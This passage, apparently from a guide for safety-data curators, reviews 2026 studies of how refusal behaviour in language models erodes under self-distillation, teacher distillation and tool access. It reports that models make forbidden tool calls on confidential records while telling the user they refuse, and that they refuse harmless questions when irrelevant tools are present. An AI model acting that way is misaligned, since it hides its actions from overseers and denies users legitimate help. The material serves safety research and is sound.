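In ThinkSafe and OPSA, the instruction pushes the model towards refusal and the teacher never changes. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) changed both conditions in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They took 20 harmful prompts that their models refused and gave the teacher an irrelevant cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing the cue. The updated student then became the teacher for the next step.

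When the teacher wrote the responses and the cue was "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance with the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. When the student wrote the responses, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%, so on-policy data reduced the increase but didn't prevent it. Replacing the cue with praise from a simulated user who accepted refusals raised Qwen's compliance to as much as 64%. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe.

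The researchers suggest that an irrelevant cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that each round amplifies the change. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on those tokens, so a small drift can eventually turn a refusal into compliance. The effect grew with model size in tests of Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The headline rates come from the stage of training at which each model was most misaligned, so they describe a bad case. The failure occurred when the researchers used gradients to pick the harmless prompts most likely to make the model unsafe, but random harmless prompts did not cause it in preliminary tests. These results show that a safe starting model and safe initial responses aren't enough to keep repeated self-training safe, though they don't imply that one round of ThinkSafe is dangerous.

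### Borrowing another model's safety

Training a model on a safer model's responses doesn't necessarily make it safer either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models on them. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. Training on its responses raised the success rate against Gemma-2-2B from 5.0% to 21.6% and against Qwen3-8B from 5.7% to 8.3%. The increase for Llama-3-8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not significant.

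A judge model classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" cases, which engage carefully with a sensitive topic or roleplay instead of simply refusing. When the researchers removed these, the jailbreak rate fell below its original level for Llama (5.9%) and Qwen (4.0%), though not for Gemma (12.0%). Much of the harm therefore came from what the responses contained, or from how the students generalized from it. Filtering did not reverse the losses in school mathematics. Llama's score had dropped from 70% to 63%, and it was 61% after filtering. The study didn't test training on the students' own responses, so it can't show how much of the loss in safety or mathematics came from using another model's text.

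Filtering can also miss unsafe behaviour that a teacher model passes to its student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found this in agents trained on filtered data. Unsafe behaviour increased by 34 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points higher than in a control in another, though results varied widely between training runs. The student's general skills barely changed, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

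A teacher can also supply corrections without writing the responses. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose developers had put safety material into its pretraining, to train the ordinary SmolLM2-1.7B. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after they fine-tuned each model on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training:

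| Safety training of the student | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM writes the responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student writes, SafeLM corrects | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student writes, an ordinary safety-trained model corrects | 1.8% | 15.8% |

All four students looked safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, only the one trained on on-policy responses with the safety-pretrained teacher stayed mostly safe. That student also kept its general ability, averaging 48% on four tests, compared with 27% for SafeLM. The experiment used only one safety-pretrained teacher, and the advantage disappeared when 20% or more of the later training data was harmful.

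### Which source to use

A simple first step is to give the student the intended instruction and measure how often its unsafe responses become safe. If they usually do, its own responses are a sensible default for training, with a filter to remove the remaining failures. Claude Sonnet 4 met this condition when it rewrote its advice using the constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja instead trained a small Qwen model on text by Claude Opus 5. The model lost coding ability, which fits the evidence about unfamiliar text, although the two datasets also differed in many other ways.

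Using a teacher model makes more sense when the student can't produce a good response even with help, as may happen with a base model that has had no safety training. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the curator can let the student write the responses and use those probabilities to correct it. Many commercial models return only text, so the curator has to train on their responses directly or have the student rephrase them first. Rephrasing should make the wording more familiar to the student, but it may also remove the judgement that made the teacher's response worth using. To limit forgetting, the curator can mix in the student's own responses to ordinary prompts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-generated text can replace pretraining data for this purpose without loss of performance.

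None of these studies compares human-written safety responses with the alternatives. Human wording can differ from the student model's own as much as another model's does, so people's time may be better spent writing the instruction, checking samples and supplying the few responses that no available model gets right. If the curator repeats the process, using the trained model to write the next responses, each round needs a safety test against the original model, because the changes between rounds may be too small to notice.

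## How the presence of a tool changes a model's behaviour

Most of the refusal and self-training experiments described so far measured what a model writes, but a model that declines a request in chat may carry it out when it has a tool to do so. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gives an extreme example from 1,500 simulated financial scenarios with fixed rules. Both models tested followed the rules every time as chatbots but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. Safety data that consists almost entirely of chat, as Claude 4's did, gives a model few examples of how to behave when it has tools.

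### A tool definition is part of the prompt

A tool definition can change a model's response, just as any other text in the prompt can. Even the wording of the tool's description can affect how often the model calls it. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called the same tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of its attempts at one kind of task, depending on which of three descriptions the prompt contained.

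The format matters too. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, compared the usual JSON definitions with plain text. In their plain format, the calendar tool from the Harbour Lettings example would look like this:

```
search_calendar(date)
- Find appointments in the office calendar.
- date: the day to search, as YYYY-MM-DD
```

One study began with harmful requests to agents and a harmless rewrite of each. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in a chat format but only 3% in an agent format, which added a role description, instructions on using tools, and JSON definitions.

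To see which addition mattered most, the researchers looked at the model's internal activations. They took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless chat requests as a direction, and scored new requests by how far they lay along it. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

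For Llama, the figure was 0.93 in chat, 0.89 with the role description and instructions, and 0.74 after the JSON definitions were added. A chat prompt of about the same length scored 0.92, so length explains little of the drop. Rewriting the definitions as plain text raised the figure to 0.89, while keeping the JSON but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 0.78. Most of the loss came from the format rather than what the tools did. A Qwen and a Mistral model showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the format itself becomes a cue to act because training in tool use repeatedly pairs JSON definitions with calls.

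### The same requests under five conditions

The agent format in that experiment changed several things at once, and the step-by-step results were for activations rather than refusals. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues at KU Leuven (2026) measured refusals at each step in eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with functions that could carry it out. In one request, the user wants the model to book a hotel and tell clients where to collect their drugs.

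The researchers kept the text of each request and changed what surrounded it:

- **Conversation:** The model has no tools, and an added line asks for an answer in plain English.
- **Agent framing:** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant with tools and encourages it to call them, but there are no tools in the prompt.
- **Tools shown:** The prompt contains seven general tools, such as email and web search, and the functions needed for the request. The added line still asks for plain English.
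- **Instruction to act:** The tools are the same, but the added line tells the model to use them.

In the third condition, the system prompt's encouragement to make calls conflicts with the request for plain English. The researchers therefore ran it a second time without that encouragement. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

| Model | Conversation | Agent framing | Tools shown, calls not encouraged | Tools shown, calls encouraged | Instruction to act |
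|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |

Framing alone changed refusal rates little; the largest shifts among the eight models were increases of about 8 percentage points. Showing the tools without the encouragement still lowered every model's refusal rate, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. The three models look almost identical in conversation, so a chat test would not have shown how much they differ when they can use tools.

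In the conditions with tools, a model counted as complying if it called the harmful function. Llama-3.1-8B made that call in about 45% of its attempts when the prompt asked only for an answer in plain English. This measure would miss harmful advice given without a call, so it could understate the effect of the tools.

In conversation, a judge model identified the refusals instead, which may exaggerate the fall for Llama. Rodríguez and colleagues left out responses that only cited a lack of tools, but they counted refusals that gave no reason. These made up 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmful requests. It also refused 21% of harmless requests without giving a reason, perhaps because it couldn't do what the user wanted. Some of the refusals in its 94% may therefore have been unrelated to the harmfulness of the request.

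A smaller experiment gave similar results for a different kind of harm. In 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to send someone private information about a third party, which the system prompt forbade. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly every time in conversation and almost never when told to act. Gemma-4-12B refused 56% of the time in conversation and 48% when told to act. The effect therefore extends beyond one benchmark, but its size depends heavily on the model.

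### Why the model refuses less

A model might refuse less because it no longer registers that a request is harmful, or because it registers the harm and goes ahead anyway. To tell these apart, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction much as Pan and colleagues had, and took a reading for each request:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s = h^{\top} \hat r$$

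Here $h$ is the model's activation just before it writes its first token, each $\mu$ is the average of $h$ over one class of requests, and $s$ is the harm reading.

A direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. In conversation, most models refused nearly all the harmful requests, whatever their reading on this direction. With tools and an instruction to act, they complied with requests that had low readings and began to refuse only above a threshold. Refusal rates in the two settings differed most for the third of requests with the lowest readings, by 43 to 98 percentage points. If this holds more generally, tools matter most for requests whose harm isn't blatant, such as redating a gas certificate.

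Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different account in *Behavior Beyond Text*. In four of the five models they studied, tool prompts lowered the activation along a similar direction, which they interpret as a weaker refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw readings fall, but activations moved about as far along randomly chosen directions, so the fall may not be specific to harm. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, this removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in the fifth, Gemma-3-27B. In most cases the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safe call. A weaker signal therefore explains at most some of the unsafe calls in most of these models.

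The threshold account places conversation and tool use on one scale, but the harm directions computed separately for each were not closely aligned (cosine similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical). Equal readings in the two settings may therefore not mean equally strong signals. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off private reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before acting might behave differently.

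### Declining in words while making the call

A model can also refuse in its message to the user while still making the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm, where the model had access to confidential records and users tried to extract them.

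All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. When the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised, they still did this in 219 runs, about 5% of those with that prompt. A prompt that encouraged tool use made the problem much worse for GPT-5.2. That model made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

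Some of these refusals may have been sincere. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model could have opened the records, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. But the query has already run by then, and anyone who reads only the message will think nothing happened. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similar mismatch in seven small open-weight models that could fetch a web page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 34% of the calls they made for harmful requests.

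Gupta and colleagues measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to a matching request with tools. Their figure is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

and it ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The two models had refused similar shares of the harmful requests in chat (67% and 75%), which again makes the chat rate a poor guide. However, the versions with tools also named particular tools in the request. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having tools with the effect of new wording, which Rodríguez and colleagues mostly avoided.

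### Models that rarely use tools

Much of the apparent safety in Command R's 10% result comes from its low use of tools in general. It used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Cartagena and Teixeira similarly caution readers about their own results. With an ordinary system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, that share ranged only from 11% to 24%, and the models looked about equally unsafe.

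That correction probably goes too far, because it discards runs where the model makes no call, which is often the right response when a user asks for records they shouldn't see. A fairer check is whether the model uses its tools when the request is legitimate. Nawal and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one about the same web page, and their models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests. A general failure to use the tool therefore can't explain the lower rates for harmful requests, which ranged from 8% to 90%.

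A model that refrains from calling a tool for the right reason can still do harm without it. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 67% of the harmful requests, mostly from its own knowledge. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a tool call would have given a rate of 8%.

### Tools that the task does not need

The functions in the KU Leuven study could carry out the harmful request, unlike an unused tool in training data. A calendar search, for example, can't redate a gas certificate. Two other studies used tools more like these unused ones.

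Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without general tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. One question asked how to pickpocket the person in a photograph. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. These increases are much smaller than most of the falls in refusal in the KU Leuven study, but the two studies used different models and requests.

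The researchers then looked only at requests that a model had refused when it had no tools. Failures were close to zero when the model made no call and became more common with each additional call. This suggests that using tools matters more than having them, although a model that is going to refuse has little reason to zoom in first, so the same pattern could appear even if the calls had no effect. A more informative experiment used a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. Models with the fake tool failed as often as models with a real one, so the new visual information wasn't the cause. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures somewhat, which fits the researchers' idea that the model loses track of the request among the tool outputs.

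In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy, harmless questions that needed no tool, across ten subjects. The models answered first with no tool and then with one that was related to the subject but did not help answer the question. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might have a tool that looks up current data about places. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one.

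The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99% to 23% when a tool was available, but it called the tool in only 8% of cases, so most of the drop came from the presence of the tool definition. In one case it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised the scores of the four affected models by 28 to 46 points. The researchers asked each question once per condition and report no confidence intervals, but a drop of 76 points over 500 questions is far too large to be noise.

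Models refused less often when they had a tool that could do the harmful task, and more often when they had a tool that couldn't answer the harmless question. Both results would make sense if models treat the tool list as a description of their job, though neither study tested this. Irrelevant tools in the prompt can also make safety measurements misleading. The Harbour Lettings assistant might decline to redate the certificate only because it has a calendar tool and treats certificates as outside its job. A judge would count that as a refusal, although the tenant's safety played no part in it.

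### Whether refusals learned in chat reach tool calls

Nearly all of these experiments changed the prompt of an already trained model. They make it plausible that safety data limited to chat leaves a gap, but they can't show that different data would close it. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, training in tool use or some combination.

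Nawal and colleagues tried one change in training, which was to fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, and then tested them with the web tool. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model still used the tool normally for harmless requests and made fewer calls for harmful ones. Some unsafe calls remained, and the researchers ran each combination only once. Refusals learned in chat can therefore carry over to tool calls to some extent. The researchers didn't train a second group on the same refusals with tool definitions in the prompt, so a curator can't tell from this experiment whether adding the definitions would have prevented more unsafe calls.

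## Adding tool definitions and system prompts to safety data

Anthropic has come closest to testing directly whether tool definitions improve safety data. Kutasov and colleagues took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some SFT, and then ran RL on several mixes of safety environments. The ordinary environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with no system prompt or only a short, simple one. For some mixes, the researchers changed part of these environments by adding tool definitions and making the system prompts more varied and complex, but left the user messages unchanged.

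Models improved faster on the honeypots when their training mix included the changed environments than when it contained only ordinary ones. This happened even though the changed environments were still chats, with a human user in every conversation and no request that needed the tools. In the honeypots, the model works on its own and can take harmful actions.

### One environment before and after

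An invented environment based on the gas certificate request shows what the two changes involve:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | You help the staff of Harbour Lettings with paperwork for 340 flats. Engineers often write the wrong date on a certificate. The office has permission to correct these slips, so don't question staff who ask for a correction. Keep replies under 150 words. |
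| Tool definitions | None | `search_calendar` (find appointments in the office calendar) and `convert_currency` (convert an amount between two currencies) |
| User message | The engineer did the gas check at Mill Road on the 9th, but the tenant moved in on the 2nd. Can you redo the certificate with the 1st on it? | The same |
| Scoring rule | High if the model declines to falsify the date, low if it complies | The same |

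The two tools are irrelevant to the certificate, but the system prompt gives the model an excuse to comply. Some of Anthropic's new system prompts were also attempts to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. In the invented example, the permission covers engineers' mistakes. To decline for the right reason, the model has to notice that the 9th was not a mistake.

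System prompts that give an excuse for a request also make scoring harder. If the excuse is good enough, the request becomes legitimate, and a scoring rule that still rewards refusal teaches the model to refuse legitimate requests. The curator has to check the rule against every new system prompt, even when the user message hasn't changed.

### How large the effect was

Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that training in the changed environments "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but in their results they report a "small but significant" gain in how fast the model improves on the honeypots. Both statements can be true if they refer to different comparisons. RL on safety environments may greatly reduce misalignment compared with the model before RL, while the tools and system prompts add only a little to what ordinary environments achieve. "Small" is the more useful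 description for a curator deciding whether to add tools and system prompts, because that decision depends on the comparison with ordinary environments.

Faster improvement also doesn't guarantee a better final model. Suppose that training on ordinary environments brings the misalignment rate down to 5% after 1,000 steps, and training on the changed ones does so after 800. The second model looks safer at step 800, but if both level off at 5%, the changes have only saved computing time. Kutasov and colleagues don't say whether the models trained on ordinary environments would have caught up.

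The changed environments may have helped because they were harder. Many RL methods sample several responses to a prompt and strengthen those that score above the group's average. When all the responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model declines with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ responses has mixed scores is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight responses per prompt, a model that refuses 98% of the time produces a mixed group of refusals and compliant responses for only 15% of prompts. If an excuse in the system prompt or a list of tools lowers its refusal rate to 80%, the share rises to 83%. Models refuse less when they have tools, at least when the tools could carry out the request, so greater difficulty is a plausible explanation for the gain. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity and don't test difficulty separately.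 A curator can get some idea of each environment's difficulty by measuring how often the model fails in it before training.

### Separating tools from system prompts

Since Anthropic changed the tools and the system prompts together, nobody knows how much either contributed. Separating them would take several training runs on the same user messages:

| Training mix | What it would help to measure |
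|---|---|
| Ordinary environments | The starting point for every comparison |
| Tool definitions only | The effect of unused tools |
| New system prompts only | The effect of the system prompts |
| Both changes | Whether the two changes strengthen or weaken each other |
| Random text of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
| One complex system prompt in every environment | The effect of complexity without variety |

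If $y_{TS}$ is the improvement on the honeypots, with $T$ and $S$ equal to 1 when the mix includes tools and new system prompts, the first four runs give

$$\text{tools} = y_{10} - y_{00}, \qquad \text{prompts} = y_{01} - y_{00}, \qquad \text{interaction} = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

Anthropic's comparison measures only $y_{11} - y_{00}$. The interaction term matters because the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Nawal and colleagues found a large interaction in an experiment on the wording of harmful requests. They varied the topic, the requested action and the specific details in all eight combinations, and measured how often seven models called a web tool. Adding the specific details lowered the rate by 3 percentage points when the topic and action were neutral, but by 17.5 points when both were harmful.

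There is good reason to suspect that the system prompts produced much of the effect. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat, using system prompts that were neutral, contained safety reminders or encouraged tool use. With safety reminders instead of a neutral prompt, the rate fell from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B. Reminders hardly helped Mistral-7B, whose rate was 25% with the neutral prompt and 23% with reminders, but the prompt encouraging tool use raised it to 49%. The rates aren't fully comparable across prompts, because the system prompt can also change which requests a model refuses in chat. The study also measured effects on finished models, and the system prompts that change behaviour in a test may not be the most useful ones to include in training data.

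Length is a less likely cause, because in the earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, a longer chat prompt barely affected how well a model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests. But that experiment, too, tested finished models, so the run with random text would still be worth doing.

The number of tools to add is also an open choice, and Kutasov and colleagues don't say how many they added. In the agent training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each task listed about 62 tools on average, from a pool of 1,107. If safety records list only two, a model could recognise safety training by its short list of irrelevant tools. Curators might do better to take the tool lists for safety data from the developer's own agent tasks, which would make safety training harder to recognise.

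### Labels for actions that can't be undone

Anthropic's added tools were irrelevant to the request. When a tool is relevant, its description can also tell the model something useful for safety, such as whether the user can undo the action. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether a model can learn to use this information. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, tasks and a calendar. Each tool has one of four labels:

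- **Pure:** It only computes something from its inputs, such as the date of next Friday.
- **Read:** It looks something up and changes nothing.
- **Write:** It makes a change that the user can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- **Destructive:** It does something irreversible, such as deleting data, paying money or sending an email that people will read.

A second label records whether repeating a call has any further effect. In a description for Harbour Lettings, the labels might look like this:

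```
delete_appointment(id)
- Remove an appointment from the office calendar.
- Effect: destructive. Repeating the call changes nothing more.
```

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers attach similar labels.

The labels also let a program score behaviour without an LLM judge. The program replays the model's calls and checks that the user confirmed every destructive one, a rule that the system prompt also states. In 498 office tasks, the original Qwen3-4B model broke this rule 94 times. After SFT on about 6,000 EffectWorld examples and 15,000 examples from public tool-use datasets, it no longer broke the rule.

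This habit did not carry over well to new tools. The researchers tested the same models on an online shop with 17 tools they had not seen in training. The original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, and the fine-tuned model made 24. In one set of 28 purchase tasks, each fine-tuned model paid without asking in 13 to 19 cases. When the simulated user complained about the wording of the answer, these models sometimes placed the order again. Training had taught the model to ask before deleting a meeting or sending an email, but it had weakened the model's earlier habit of asking before spending money.

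In that run, the model saw each tool's name, description and parameters but not the labels, so it could have learned to confirm before calling tools with particular names without learning the general rule. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another model with the labels in the tool descriptions. They also replaced the tool names with synonyms in a third of the EffectWorld examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, but the improvement was not significant and the original model had made only 7. The share of purchase tasks that the model completed correctly, with confirmation, rose from 32% to 50%.

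Here, too, the researchers changed two things at once, so even the small improvement might have come from the new names. They think the model needs to see destructive tools under many more names before the labels will help, but they haven't tested this.

Three other small models showed the same pattern, with 1 or 2 unconfirmed destructive calls before training and 6 to 45 afterwards. Those increases are harder to interpret because the original models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, and a model that rarely reaches the checkout has few chances to pay without asking. Qwen3-4B completed 74% of the tasks before training and 83% afterwards, so its increase is better evidence that the training did harm.

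The researchers also tried punishing bad calls. They continued training with direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad next steps, with unconfirmed destructive calls among the bad ones. The number of these calls in the shop fell to 5, but the model completed 67% of tasks, compared with 84% for a model given the same amount of extra SFT.

### Learning when not to call a tool

When a training prompt includes tools and the response is a refusal, the example also shows the model not calling a tool. If a dataset contains too many of these examples, the model may stop using tools that it needs. Kovalenko and Redchych accidentally caused a version of this problem. About 780 of their public training examples, under 4% of the mix, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Together with other examples that began without a call, these reduced the model's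 accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, from 88.0% to 31.4%. The model answered 374 of 400 simple requests without making a call, and in 255 of those answers it denied having access to the tool it had just been given.

The researchers' own tests did not reveal the drop in accuracy, because the same model completed 99% of the office tasks. To fix it, they removed 1,751 public examples with refusal templates, limited the share of public examples that began without a tool call, and removed an arithmetic question from their own data. Accuracy recovered to 84.8%. The filter also removed examples of correctly declining to call a tool, so the model became more likely to call one that didn't fit the request.

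They then tried adding two kinds of correct refusal to the filtered data. In the first, they removed the necessary tool from the prompt, so that the model had to explain what was missing. In the second, they offered a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. For these near misses, they kept only cases that the original model already declined, and used its own answers as the training responses. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

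| Training data | Accuracy when a call is needed | Correct refusals when no tool fits | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Filtered | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Filtered, with labels and new tool names | 85.5% | 75.0% | 19 |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Filtered, with near misses | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

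Training on examples with missing tools did not help the model when a tool was present but unsuitable. Training on examples with unsuitable tools restored correct refusals to the original model's level on these prompts, but on a second set, contributed by users, the model declined correctly slightly less often than the original (77.6% against 81.1%). This training also made the model much more likely to pay, cancel or refund without asking, perhaps because it had learned to choose between calling a tool and declining, and to skip the confirmation. A curator who wants a model to decline, ask and act at the right times should include examples of all three and measure each separately.

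These results come from single training runs on a small model with LoRA, so a large model with a much broader training mix may be less fragile. The stock refusals were also about missing abilities rather than harm. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who adds unused tools to thousands of refusals. A sensible precaution is to include the same tools in other records where the user's request requires them. For instance, an employee at Harbour Lettings might ask when the next gas check is due, and the model should search the calendar. Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether their changed environments affected the model's use of tools.

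### From written refusals to tool calls

A curator might avoid this risk by leaving tools out of the safety data, if written refusals were enough to stop harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning seven models on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. No record contained a tool definition or a call. They then gave each model the web tool and tested it on 296 new harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same pages, which had nearly always led to a call before training.

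| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before | Calls for harmful requests, after | Calls for harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

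For the first three models, refusals written for chat clearly carried over to tool calls, though the models still made the call for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B lost some of its ordinary tool use. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, so their 0% rate of harmful tool calls isn't evidence of better judgement. Qwen began to repeat the text that opens a tool call, whatever the request.

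The training setup may partly explain these failures. Nawal and colleagues used only eight different refusals, so each appeared with ten harmful requests. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that such repetition makes a model refuse too broadly. Nawal and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model. The table counts only tool calls, so it doesn't show whether the trained models gave harmful answers without using the tool.

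They also tried to reduce harmful calls without training by adding a safety warning to the system prompt and rewriting the tool's description to discourage unsafe use. With both changes, the average rate of harmful calls across six models fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. Hermes-3 improved most, from 78.7% to 42.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse, from 69.6% to 72.0%. The published figures for individual models combine the two changes, so they don't show how much the rewritten description would help on its own.

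For Llama-3.1-8B, the warnings lowered the rate of harmful calls by 16 points and the fine-tuning lowered it by 20. For Hermes-3, the reductions were 36 and 55 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments have different starting rates, but it suggests that a curator should try a better prompt before fine-tuning, and then measure the benefit of fine-tuning against the prompted model.

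### Safety examples that include tool use

Other researchers put tools directly into the safety examples and make them relevant to the request. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods. AgentAlign, a 2025 dataset, combines refusals of harmful agent requests with examples in which the model completes harmless ones by using tools over several steps. A related RL method trains the model to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Kovalenko and Redchych found the same choices hard to teach together. FATE (2026) turns the model's own failures into corrected examples, then filters them by security, usefulness and whether they refuse unnecessarily.

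ToolSafety, published by Yuejin Xie and colleagues in 2025, is another dataset for this purpose. According to Nawal and colleagues, it covers direct, indirect and multi-step cases. Data like this can show the model whether to make a particular tool call with particular arguments, a decision that chat refusals leave out. To find out how much this adds, Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing training on written refusals alone, examples of tool decisions alone, and both together, with equal budgets. The comparison could also include Anthropic's chat refusals with unused tools, which are much easier to produce because nobody has to simulate the tools' results.

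A fair comparison would use tools that don't appear in the training data, since the model looked much safer in EffectWorld's office tests than it was in the shop. *ToolSafe* (2026) shows one way to divide the data. Its guardrail, a separate safety check on each proposed tool call, was trained on data from AgentAlign and three domains of a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, and tested on that benchmark's other seven domains and two further benchmarks. Transfer between domains can work well in some systems. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on for a frozen model on one tool domain and kept the success rate of attacks below 7% in eight others.

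A model can also fail with familiar tools when the situation is unfamiliar. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for such failures in environments from three agent safety benchmarks, including ToolSafety. They extracted safety rules from each benchmark's test cases and chose a small set that prevented the unsafe behaviour in those cases. They then used a language model to write hundreds of new scenarios for the same tools, and added the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time. With every rule in the prompt, more than 20% of the new scenarios still led to unsafe behaviour.

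That figure probably includes some cases where a rule applied and the agent ignored it, so it may overstate how much the benchmarks miss. But the scenarios are useful to a curator. In one type, a search returns several matches and the agent picks one without asking. In others, the user has told the agent not to check with them. EffectWorld has a similar test, in which two contacts share a first name and the model should ask which one the user means. None of the Qwen3-4B models passed it, with or without fine-tuning, and one invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. The training data used the same tools but had no examples of two contacts with the same name.

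## Keeping the gains when other training is added

Safety data is usually a small part of a model's training data, which also covers coding, mathematics and tool use. A company that deploys the model may fine-tune it again for its own work. All of this training changes the same weights, so if the later data contains no safety examples, the model can lose its ability to decline a request without any rise in training error. According to Shang and colleagues, ordinary safety post-training is easy to overwrite because it uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only slightly.

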